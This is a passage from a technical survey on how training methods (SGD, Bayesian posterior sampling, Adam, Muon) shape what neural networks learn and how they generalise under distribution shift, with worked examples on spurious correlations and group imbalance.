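An older argument connects SGD to the posterior through the noise in its gradients. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) considers SGD with a constant step size, which first moves to a minimum and then keeps bouncing around it. With suitable settings, the positions it visits approximate samples from the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states a condition for this. If the gradient noise were equally large in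 all directions and at all weights, SGD would follow a Langevin equation, which describes a particle that moves downhill under random kicks. In the long run, such a particle visits each weight setting w with probability proportional to

exp(−cost(w)/T)

where the temperature T depends on the noise, and T = 1 gives the posterior. The noise in real training differs between directions. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) adds that noise models of this kind assume a quadratic loss around each minimum, while the minima of neural networks are degenerate: the weights can move in some directions with little or no change in the loss.

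Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which covers degenerate minima, describes each minimum by a learning coefficient λ. As ε shrinks, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. With one weight, a loss of w² gives λ = ½ and a loss of w⁴ gives λ = ¼. After n examples, a minimum's share of the posterior is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), so at n = 10,000 the flatter minimum has about ten times the posterior probability of the other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that simplicity in this theory means a small λ rather than few parameters.

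The same survey stresses that the theory applies exactly to Bayesian learning but not directly to SGD. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to prefer the more degenerate solutions, though it describes a result in which gradient descent with added Gaussian noise is drawn towards them. Researchers can also sample weights near a trained solution to estimate λ there. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), changes in this local estimate during training correspond to qualitative changes in the model's behaviour. λ is therefore useful for measuring SGD's solutions, but this doesn't establish that SGD samples them from the posterior.

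### Bayesian averaging under covariate shift

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that averaging over the posterior often makes predictions less reliable under a shift. This suggests that the posterior is not simply a better version of what SGD does.

They sampled weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that approximates the posterior closely, and averaged the predictions of 90 samples. For comparison, they used SGD with weight decay, a ridge penalty on the network's weights, to find the most probable setting of the weights. They also averaged the predictions of an ensemble of ten such networks. They trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without augmentation. The test data included corrupted versions of both, as well as SVHN house numbers for the MNIST models and STL-10 photographs for the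 CIFAR-10 models.

The table gives the accuracy of a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST:

| Test images | Most probable weights | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% |

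The Bayesian average and the single solution differ by 0.3 points on unchanged images and by 27 points on noisy ones. With a larger network, a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average scored more than 5 points higher than the single solution on unchanged images, but on heavily pixelated images it scored 44% and the single solution 69%. With convolutional networks trained on MNIST, the Bayesian average scored nearly 20 points lower than the single solution on SVHN. On STL-10, however, the Bayesian average beat the single solution, though not the ensemble.

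The ensembles directly test the claim about SGD. If each run were a posterior sample on all inputs, an average of several runs would behave like the Bayesian average. On MNIST images with altered brightness or added fog, convolutional ensembles stayed above 90% accuracy, while the Bayesian average with one common prior was no better than random guessing. These runs included weight decay, so they do not refute Mingard and colleagues' measurements, but they do show that the claim does not hold on all inputs for SGD as practitioners often use it.

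### Pixels that are always black

Many pixels at the border of the MNIST images are black, with value zero, in every training image. A first-layer weight w attached to one of these pixels affects the network only through the product w × pixel. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is the pixel's value times an error signal, so the gradient is always zero.

The value of w then depends on the learning rule. Plain SGD leaves it at its starting value. With weight decay of strength μ and step size η, each step multiplies w by 1 − ημ. For η = 0.1 and μ = 0.001, 37% of the starting value remains after 10,000 steps and about 0.005% after 100,000. In Bayesian sampling, the posterior distribution of w is the same as its prior, because the data contain no information about w.

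Now suppose that 100 such pixels feed into a linear output, and that deployment adds independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 to each of them. If the weights have variance 1, the noise in the output has variance

100 × 1 × 0.5² = 25

and so a standard deviation of 5. If the output was +1 without noise and its sign determines the class, the effect is as follows:

| Learning rule | Standard deviation of the 100 weights | Output noise | Chance of the wrong sign |
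|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sample, unit-variance prior | 1 | 5 | 42% |
| SGD without decay, start at the same scale | 1 | 5 | 42% |
| SGD without decay, start at a tenth of that scale | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| SGD with weight decay, trained for long enough | 0 | 0 | 0% |

All four predictors give identical outputs on every training image and every test image from P if their other weights are equal. In a comparison of functions on 100 MNIST test images, such as Mingard and colleagues', they count as one function if the border pixels in those images are also black. Close agreement between SGD and the posterior on such images therefore does not show which row of the table describes a given network. Neither does the learning coefficient λ, because a weight that never affects the training loss adds nothing to it.

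The table describes single posterior samples. In a linear model, averaging over the posterior removes the problem because the random weights on the border pixels have mean zero and their effects cancel. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the average prediction then equals the prediction from the most probable weights. In a network, the nonlinearity prevents this cancellation. If a ReLU unit should receive 0 and instead receives noise with standard deviation 5, its average output is about 2 however many samples are averaged, because ReLU sets negative inputs to zero.

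The same happens in any direction in which the training inputs do not vary. Pixels that are always black are one example, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between two features that always coincide is another. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST by adding noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This noise harmed the Bayesian average but hardly affected the most probable network. With noise along the 50 directions of most variation, the two were about equally robust. Networks trained without weight decay were still competitive under corruption because standard starting weights are small. Larger starting weights made most corruptions more harmful, as the table would suggest.

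Their remedy is to change the prior, giving first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs vary little. On noisy MNIST images, this raised the accuracy of a convolutional Bayesian average from 32.7% to 58.3%. The new prior needs no labels and no data from Q, but it assumes that directions in which the training inputs don't vary are irrelevant in deployment.

The new prior also did not help with another kind of shift, in which ten added pixels revealed the class in training but not in deployment. Because these pixels vary in training, the prior allows their weights a wide range. Under this shift, the convolutional Bayesian average scored about 64% with either prior, compared with 49% for the most probable weights and 73% for the ensemble.

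## Gradient descent, Adam and Muon

The choice of optimiser can greatly affect what a network predicts outside the training distribution, although Mingard and colleagues regarded it as a second-order effect on which function the network learns. Networks trained with gradient descent, Adam and Muon can fit the same training data perfectly and still give opposite labels to a new input. Researchers disagree about which of the three optimisers works best under distribution shift.

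Adam has long been the default optimiser for deep networks. Muon, introduced in 2024, trains faster. Models that use it include DeepSeek-V4 (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026, *To Use or not to Use Muon*).

### Three update rules

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a weight with ten times the gradient moves ten times as far. Adam largely removes this difference. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of the squared gradient:

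m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

After correcting both averages for having started at zero, it updates the weight by

w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a small stability constant that prevents division by zero. If β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero, the fraction is g/|g|, so every weight moves by exactly η. Theorists often study this simplification, called sign descent, in place of Adam.

Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. One can write any gradient matrix as G = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length 1. The diagonal of Σ contains the singular values, which give the strength of the gradient along each pair of directions. Muon sets every nonzero singular value to 1:

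W ← W − η UVᵀ

Muon applies this rule to a running average of the gradients and approximates UVᵀ, because computing it exactly is slow. Spectral descent is a simplified version of Muon that uses the current gradient and the exact UVᵀ.

A gradient matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has a singular value of 3 along (1, 1), the pattern that the two rows share, and a singular value of 1 along (1, −1), the pattern in which they differ.

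| Rule | Rows of the step, before multiplying by −η | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Spectral descent | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

### Which margin each one maximises

On separable data with logistic loss, gradient descent tends to the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin. Sign descent and spectral descent have similar limits with different measures of length. Each rule takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of the same size. Gradient descent measures size by the Euclidean length of the step, sign descent by the largest change to any weight, and spectral descent by the largest singular value (the spectral norm).

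The same measures appear in the limit of training. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, relate the final direction of the weights to the problem

minimise ‖w‖, subject to y f(x; w) ≥ 1 on every training example

For gradient descent, ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights. For Adam, it is the largest absolute value of any weight, and for Muon it is the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix. Solving this problem is equivalent to maximising the margin in the corresponding norm.

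Consider a linear classifier without a bias term, trained from zero on a single positive example, (3, 1). Every gradient is a multiple of (3, 1), so gradient descent moves the weights in that direction. Under Adam without the stability constant, m/√v is the same for both weights, because their gradients always differ by the same factor of 3. The weights therefore move along (1, 1). Each direction has the larger margin in its own measure:

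| Direction of the weights | Euclidean distance from (3, 1) to the border | Distance if the changes to the two features add up |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3.16 | 3.33 |
| (1, 1) | 2.83 | 4.00 |

Both classifiers label the training example correctly. On the new input (1, −2), the first outputs 3 − 2 = 1 and the second outputs 1 − 2 = −1, so they give opposite labels. If deployment inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the classifiers disagree on about 15% of them.

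Muon gives the same direction as gradient descent here, because a single row of weights has only one nonzero singular value. The two can differ when the weights form a larger matrix. Suppose the input is a 2 × 2 grid of numbers, the weights are a matrix of the same shape, and the output is the sum of each number times its weight. If the only training example is a positive one with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), each method's weights end up proportional to its step in the first table. On a new grid with rows (−1, 3) and (3, −1), the outputs are 2 for gradient descent, 4 for sign descent and −2 for spectral descent.

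### What the margin theorem requires

Earlier work proved which margins Adam and Muon maximise for linear models. Gronich and Vardi extend these results to smooth, homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if doubling every weight multiplies its output by 2^L for some fixed L. Their theorem covers two-class problems with an exponentially tailed loss and infinitely small steps. The learning rate must decay faster than t^(1/L − 1), but slowly enough that the total distance the weights can travel is unlimited. For L = 2, a learning rate of 1/t meets both conditions, but a constant rate fails the first.

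They also assume that the direction of the weights converges and that the limit classifies every training example correctly with a positive margin. The conclusion is weaker than for linear models, because the limit is only guaranteed to satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Many points can satisfy these conditions in a network, and some may not be maxima. Ordinary ReLU networks are not smooth, so extending the result to them requires a further assumption, which Gronich and Vardi found to be violated in their experiments with such networks.

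The stability constant ε also affects which margin Adam maximizes. As training continues, the gradients shrink until ε dominates the denominator. Adam's steps are then nearly proportional to the gradient, so an earlier theorem for Adam with ε gives the Euclidean margin. Gronich and Vardi leave ε out because in practice it is usually negligible throughout training. Even in linear models, Adam can fail to maximize the maximum-coordinate margin when it processes small batches in a fixed order.

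Networks with one hidden layer were trained to separate even from odd digits in 2,048 MNIST images until the loss fell to 10⁻⁸. Muon reached the largest spectral-norm margin, and gradient descent with normalised steps reached the largest Euclidean margin. Sign descent with momentum reached the largest maximum-coordinate margin, followed by Adam. The ordering was the same for ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover.

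Engineers often use Muon for the weight matrices and Adam for the remaining parameters. The theorem then gives a hybrid norm that depends on the ratio of the two optimizers' learning rates. If Muon's rate is 80 times Adam's, a weight matrix with a spectral norm of 80 counts as much as a single Adam-trained parameter of size 1. Engineers normally tune this ratio for speed, but changing it also changes the inductive bias.

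These results describe the limit of training, and real networks, like Hill and colleagues' retrained last layers, may stop far from it. Comparing margins also may not explain why two optimisers learn different solutions. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that in a variant of their main example, a straight border and a bent one both satisfy the first-order conditions for both the Euclidean and the maximum-coordinate margin. They had to analyse the course of training to explain why gradient descent learns the straight border and sign descent learns the bent one.

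### The order of learning

Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity, show how the courses of training differ. With two layers, the output is VUx, so the network can represent only linear functions. Suppose the inputs have equal variance in all directions, training minimises squared error, and the weights start very small and aligned with the singular directions of the target. The target splits into components with singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, and the network learns each component independently.

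Under gradient flow, the learned strength σ of a component with target strength s follows

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

Growth is slow while σ is small, and it is faster for larger s. The time to learn a component is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns the strongest component first and the others one by one. Between components, training slows down near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes although the loss is not at a minimum. Under spectral descent,

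σ = t² until it reaches s, and s from then on

All components grow at the same speed, so the weakest reaches its target strength first. The table shows two components with target strengths of 4 and 1. Gradient flow starts with both at 0.001, and spectral descent starts with both at zero.

| Time | Gradient flow, strong | Gradient flow, weak | Spectral descent, strong | Spectral descent, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
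| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The two methods measure time in different units, so only the order of events within each method is informative. At time 2, gradient flow has learned a rank-one function, which responds to a single direction of the input. Dragutinović and colleagues call this gradual increase in rank a simplicity bias. Spectral descent does not have this bias, but both methods end at the same function. In this setting, their inductive biases differ only if training stops early, much like those of weighted and unweighted training.

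The spectral result comes from *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025), which applies the same idea to imbalanced classes. In one of its examples, a linear model learns three classes that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. According to the paper's formulas, when gradient descent has learned 90% of the component for the most common class, it has learned only 70% of the component for the rarest. By then, spectral descent has fully learned the rarest class's component. If all classes are equally common in deployment, spectral descent therefore has a lower loss than gradient descent when training stops early, but the gap disappears with further training.

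Nobody has derived such curves for full Adam, because using a separate step size for each weight mixes the components. Dragutinović and colleagues note that sign descent behaves exactly like spectral descent in a deep linear network whose matrices are diagonal.

### Shifts on which Adam and Muon do better

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues argue that the simplicity bias of SGD makes networks rely on spurious features and that Adam learns richer ones. By simplicity they mean a nearly linear decision boundary. In their main example, the negative examples form one cluster on the left and the positive examples form two on the right, one above the other. They prove that gradient flow in a two-layer ReLU network learns a straight vertical boundary, which ignores the second feature, and that sign descent learns a bent boundary closer to the optimal one. The proof assumes unlimited data, a linear loss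 and a fixed output layer. In simulations with full Adam and logistic loss, the accuracy gap was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

The gap between Adam and SGD was much larger with a spurious feature. They trained a two-layer network to separate the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2, with a red patch in the corner of every 0 and a green patch on the other digits. In the test set, they swapped the colours. Adam reached 86% accuracy and SGD 66.6%, so the SGD network relied more on the patch. Its decision boundary was also closer to linear, as it agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

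They also built images by joining an MNIST digit (0 or 1) to a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit matched the label in 95% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy was 14.2% with Adam and 0.8% with SGD, so both networks relied mostly on the digit. After the researchers retrained the last layer on balanced data, the figures rose to 84.7% and 71.0%. The Adam network had therefore learned more about the vehicles than its original predictions showed.

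On four standard benchmarks, they report significantly better worst-group accuracy with Adam, but the evidence varies:

| Dataset | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds) | 71.9 ± 0.9% | 73.4 ± 2.6% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 67.6 ± 3.1% | 68.2 ± 2.7% |
| MultiNLI (relations between sentences) | 54.4 ± 1.6% | 67.2 ± 1.9% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 43.7 ± 4.2% | 69.6 ± 2.2% |

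The differences are within the spread between runs on the two image datasets but large on the two text datasets. On CivilComments, however, SGD was also 11 points behind on average across groups, so part of its deficit may come from training the language model poorly rather than from a preference for spurious features.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues report a similar advantage for full Muon. They coloured MNIST digits so that colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images. All the optimisers they compared reached nearly perfect accuracy on images with the usual colour. Muon did better than the momentum versions of normalised gradient descent and sign descent on images with the opposite colour, especially early in training. The strongest components of the images encoded colour and weaker ones encoded the digit's shape, as their explanation requires.

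### Shifts on which SGD does better

Dragutinović and colleagues designed a similar test and got the opposite result. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST image in a position that depended on the digit, so either the digit or the pixel alone predicted the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network with SGD or full Muon. For deployment, they either removed the pixel or moved it to the position for a different digit.

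With the pixel at its default brightness, the SGD network relied on the digit for longer than the Muon network did and reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel. Adam could also do worse than SGD. When pixel and digit conflicted, the final SGD network followed the digit more often, while the final Muon network followed the pixel more often. As the pixel got brighter, Muon overtook SGD. The results were similar when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.

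Peak accuracy is an optimistic measure, because finding the peak requires test images from Q. However, SGD's bias towards the digit persisted in a run of 100 epochs, ten times the usual length. A linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could recover both cues from either network, so both networks had learned both cues but differed in how strongly they used each one.

Their other main experiment has seven input domains and seven output domains, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Each input domain encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the task is always to map each number to the same output vector. Every domain has its own linear encoder or decoder, and all share a 64 × 64 hidden layer. In training, each input domain occurs with only two output domains, so the network sees 14 of the 49 possible pairings.

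SGD and spectral descent both reduced the training loss to nearly zero, but only the SGD network gave correct outputs on the 35 pairings left out of training. The shared layer had an effective rank of about 4 after SGD, which is all the task needs, and a much higher one after spectral descent. Spectral descent is a simplified version of Muon, so this test is not direct evidence about the full optimiser.

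The explanation is again speed. A mapping shared by many pairings receives gradients from all of them, so gradient descent learns the mapping before it can memorise the pairings separately. Spectral descent removes that advantage. In the first table, gradient descent moves three times as far along the pattern the rows share as along the pattern in which they differ, while spectral descent moves equally far along both.

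Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar result for full Muon in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When tested on steps of −2, the SGD model did nearly as well as on steps of 2, while the Muon and Adam models did poorly. SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers switched from squared error to cross-entropy, added layer normalisation or ordinary feed-forward layers, or reduced the size of the attention heads.

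### Which feature is stronger

The two sets of results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the stronger feature in training stays valid under Q. SGD learns the stronger feature first and relies on it more. Adam and Muon spread learning more evenly across features, which helps when the stronger feature is spurious and hurts when it stays valid.

| Test | Stronger cue in training | Cue that is valid in deployment | Better optimiser |
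|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | Patch | Digit | Adam rather than SGD |
| Coloured digits | Colour | Shape | Muon, mainly early in training |
| Very bright pixel | Pixel | Digit | Muon rather than SGD |
| Fainter pixel | Digit | Digit | SGD rather than Muon |
| Seven domains | Shared mapping | Shared mapping | SGD rather than simplified Muon |

The pixel experiment is the best evidence for this account because only the brightness changes. A linear model shows why brightness should affect SGD more than Adam. The gradient for a pixel's weight is proportional to the pixel's brightness c, and changing the weight changes the output by c times as much. One step of gradient descent therefore changes the pixel's contribution to the output in proportion to c², while one step of sign descent changes it in proportion to c. Tripling the brightness speeds up learning from the pixel ninefold under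 gradient descent but only threefold under sign descent. The same pattern appears in the example with the point (3, 1), where the larger feature supplies 90% of the output after gradient descent and 75% after Adam.

Most of these experiments have no independent measure of a feature's strength, which weakens the account. The researchers did compute the components of the coloured-digit images. For the pixel, however, Dragutinović and colleagues inferred the strengths from the networks' behaviour, so a feature counts as strong partly because SGD relied on it. To predict results on a new dataset, researchers would need to measure feature strength before training.

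The remaining disagreement between the two papers is narrower than their titles suggest. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues accept that a simplicity bias can improve accuracy on inputs from P, and argue that it does harm under certain shifts. The examples of the fainter pixel and the seven domains show that it can also help under a shift. As with the two features that coincide in training, we cannot tell from the training data alone which kind of shift to expect.

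### Evidence from language models

Little of this evidence comes from networks of realistic size. The largest comparison is by Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained two GPT-2-style language models, with 124 million and 354 million parameters, and Muon did better than Adam both on corrupted text and after fine-tuning on new tasks. They also trained image classifiers with 11 million and 22 million parameters on ImageNet, and Muon did better than both Adam and SGD on corrupted images.

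Corruption is a different kind of shift from a spurious feature that stops predicting the label. Muon also learns faster, and all the optimisers had the same training budget, so part of Muon's lead on corrupted text could come from fitting text better in general. Ruan and colleagues found that Muon's hidden layers had a higher effective rank, which they associate with better transfer to new tasks, but Dragutinović and colleagues took a high effective rank as a sign of memorisation in the seven-domain experiment. A high rank can accompany either result, depending on whether the new task needs the extra directions or the shared rule.

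Ruan and colleagues left SGD out of the language comparison because it does not train language models effectively. Their results therefore cannot show whether SGD's simplicity bias would help a language model under a shift. There is some reason to doubt it, because cross-entropy, layer normalisation and feed-forward layers each removed SGD's advantage in the small transformer, and all three are standard in language models.

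## Spurious correlation and group imbalance

In the tests of optimisers, networks relied more on a spurious feature when it was strong. They usually also rely on it more when it agrees with the label more often in training. This agreement can be described as a correlation between the feature and the label, or as an imbalance between a majority group, where the two agree, and a minority group, where they don't. Mehta's November 2025 preprint, *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, proposes a general rule for when such descriptions are equivalent. The biases in its title are flaws in data and predictions, such as spurious correlation, class imbalance and unfairness to a protected group. Mehta calls two of them equivalent if they lower worst-group accuracy by the same amount.

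### Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST

Waterbirds, one of two standard benchmarks for spurious features that Mehta uses, consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. According to *ExMap* (2024), seabirds such as albatrosses and waterfowl such as mallards count as waterbirds, and all others as landbirds. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, while in the test set each kind of bird is equally common on both backgrounds. *SpurLens* (2025) found that multimodal language models also do worse on the unusual combinations, even without training on this dataset, but cautions that the pasted images may confuse them for other reasons.

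ColoredMNIST colours handwritten digits so that colour predicts the label in training but not in deployment. In the original 2019 version, Arjovsky and colleagues also made a quarter of the labels wrong on purpose. A model that reads every digit perfectly therefore matches the label only 75% of the time, and colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the bird always determines the label.

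### A measure that ignores accuracy

Mehta measures bias as the mutual information between a model's prediction and an attribute, such as the background, given the label. This is the number of bits that the prediction reveals about the attribute to someone who already knows the label. If a model predicts from the background alone, and the background matches the label 95% of the time in each class, the measure is 0.29 bits. If the predictions don't depend on the background within either class, the measure is zero.

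The main theorem considers two problems whose measures differ by at most ε and whose features overlap by at least η. It states that

difference in worst-group accuracy ≤ C√ε/η

where C depends on the smoothness of the loss and the size of the feature space. If the measures are equal, the worst-group accuracies should therefore be equal too.

A counterexample, which is not in the preprint, shows that the theorem fails as stated. Suppose a single binary feature x predicts a binary label through f(x) = x. In one problem x is correct 95% of the time, and in the other 70%. In both, the attribute is independent of x given the label, so both measures are zero. For each label, the two distributions of x share a probability of 0.70 on the correct value and 0.05 on the wrong one, so the overlap is 0.75. The bound is zero, but the worst-group accuracies are 95% and 70%. A measure of zero guarantees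 that accuracy within a class is the same for every value of the attribute, but it does not determine that accuracy.

The theorem would still fail if the features had to be equally informative, because the measure also gives little weight to rare groups. Suppose that x always matches the label and the attribute matches it on 99.9% of inputs. A model that returns x has a measure of zero and a worst-group accuracy of 100%, while one that returns the attribute has a measure of 0.011 bits and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. As the exceptions become rarer, the second model's measure tends to zero but the gap in worst-group accuracy stays at 100 points, so no fixed C is large enough.

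The proof wrongly uses Fano's inequality as an upper bound on error, when it gives a lower bound. For example, if the input leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about a binary label, the inequality implies that any predictor is wrong at least 5% of the time, but a bad predictor can be wrong much more often.

### Correlation and ratio

Mehta also gives a formula for converting between the two descriptions. With balanced labels, a spurious correlation of strength a should have the same effect as an imbalance of

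r = (1 + a)/(1 − a)

to 1 between the groups. If the attribute matches the label with the same probability p in both classes, the correlation is a = 2p − 1 and the ratio of matching to non-matching examples is p/(1 − p), which is the same number as r. For a = 0.9, p is 0.95 and the ratio is 19 to 1. In this case the formula is an identity, since it describes one dataset in two ways. It therefore cannot show that two different flaws have the same effect.

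The formula fails when the attribute is not symmetric across the labels. If the attribute matches the label for 99% of one class and 91% of the other, the correlation is still about 0.9, but the ratio of matching to non-matching examples is 99 to 1 in the first class and about 10 to 1 in the second.

Unbalanced labels cause a similar problem in Waterbirds. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) cut each of the dataset's four groups to the size of the smallest, which left 4.6% of the training images. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, therefore makes up about 1.2% of the full training set. Since 95% of each class appears on its usual background, landbirds on land make up about 73%. The largest group is about 60 times as large as the smallest, although the ratio of usual to unusual backgrounds within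 each class is 19 to 1.

The harm from class imbalance can depend on the number of examples in the smaller class, not only on the ratio between classes. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) points out that when one class has very few examples, irrelevant features can match it by chance. With 5 positive examples, about 31 of 1,000 random binary features will equal 1 on all of them, but with 50, almost certainly none will. Extra negatives can expose such coincidences, but with diminishing returns.

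### The reported agreement

Mehta tested the predictions on six datasets and three architectures, and reports in the preprint that they hold to within 3% in worst-group accuracy, but counts gaps of up to 5.8 points as agreement. The gaps were smaller for Waterbirds and one version of ColoredMNIST. The worst-group accuracies were 73.8% and 71.2% with a ResNet-50, and the other two architectures gave gaps of 2.3 and 1.8 points.

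Even a close match can be misleading. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, as in the original ColoredMNIST, 71% is nearly the best possible accuracy, while 74% on Waterbirds leaves much room for improvement. Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on training settings. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found that it varied by more than 20 points on CelebA with the learning rate and weight decay. Mehta used only one learning rate and one weight decay, so a match within a few points may not hold if either changes.

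### How many examples the model has to memorise

Other work explains better how imbalance combines with a learner's inductive bias. Sagawa and colleagues trained models of different sizes with weights that gave every group equal influence. Larger models had a lower average error but a higher worst-group error:

| Data | Best worst-group error of a small model | Worst-group error of overparameterised models |
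|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 25.6% | over 60% for the largest |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% |

The small models could not fit all the training data, so fitting only the majority would have given them a high weighted loss. The overparameterised models fitted every training example but still did badly on new minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that these models are biased towards the solution that memorises the fewest examples.

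Their simulation has 3,000 training examples, of which 10% are in the minority. The core features, the ones that matter in deployment, are noisy. Averaging all 100 of them gives the right label 84% of the time, so a model that uses them has to memorise about 480 exceptions. The spurious features reveal the attribute almost perfectly, so a model that uses them has to memorise only the minority examples, about 300. If the groups were equal in size, a model that used the spurious features would have to memorise about 1,500 examples, and using the core features would require less memorising. In the balanced simulation, larger models did indeed do better on the worst group.

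They proved a version of this for linear classifiers with many noise features, which the classifier can use to memorise examples. The squared length of the classifier's weight vector grows with the number of minority examples if it relies on the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole training set if it relies on the core feature. The maximum-margin classifier has the shortest weight vector that fits the training data, so with enough imbalance it uses the spurious feature and misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. However, the theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, far more than in the experiments.

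The count also explains why discarding majority examples works when weighting doesn't. Weights leave the maximum-margin classifier unchanged, but discarding majority examples reduces the number of exceptions that a core-feature model has to memorise. On CelebA, a large model trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained with weights on all the data. Their average errors were almost equal.

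### When the core feature is always right

Noise in the core feature cannot fully explain the results on Waterbirds, because a model that can identify every bird correctly has no exceptions to memorise. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, therefore studied tasks in which the core feature always determines the label and a linear classifier can use it.

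In the simplest such task, the core feature equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, and the spurious feature is 2y for the majority and −2y for the minority. The maximum-margin classifier gives the spurious feature a weight of zero, however rare the minority is.

But real examples differ in difficulty, and a large group is more likely than a small one to include very hard cases. Suppose the core feature is y for the hardest majority examples but 4y for the hardest minority examples. The maximum-margin weights are then 0.4 on the core feature and 0.3 on the spurious one. If the spurious feature of a hard majority example with label +1 changes sign in deployment, the output becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which has the wrong sign.

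Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. They measure it by the ratio q between the length of the shortest core-only classifier that fits the minority with a margin of 1 and the length of the one that fits all the data. For a spurious feature with values of ±1, they prove that its weight satisfies

1 − 2√q ≤ weight ≤ 1/q − 1

If q is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, so flipping the feature lowers y times the output by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1. If q is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. Between these extremes the bounds constrain the weight little, since the lower bound is negative for any q above ¼. The argument also depends on the assumption that more data require a longer classifier, which the researchers observed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but did not explain.

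Their other mechanism, statistical skew, comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. Take the simplest task again, but with spurious values of ±1 and a majority share of p. At the first step, gradient descent moves the spurious weight in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is also the correlation between the feature and the label. Later steps correct this very slowly. Under gradient flow on the exponential loss, starting from zero,

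core weight + spurious weight = log(1 + 2pt)

core weight − spurious weight = log(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

For p = 0.95, the spurious weight is 37% of the core weight at t = 100 and still 11% at t = 10⁶. If the spurious feature points the wrong way and is five times its usual size, the classifier from t = 100 fails but the one from t = 10⁶ succeeds. With balanced groups, the spurious weight stays at zero.

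To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of every image, one in which the spurious feature matched the label and one in which it opposed the label. They repeated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating images does not change the geometry of a dataset, but networks trained on the imbalanced data relied more on the spurious feature, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

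### Margins that differ between groups

Puli and colleagues show that a classifier can rely more on a spurious feature than on a perfectly predictive one, even when the classifier has fewer parameters than training examples. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature always equalled the label, another was ten times as large and matched the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was around 10⁻⁹, but accuracy was below 50% on data where the spurious feature matched only 10% of the labels.

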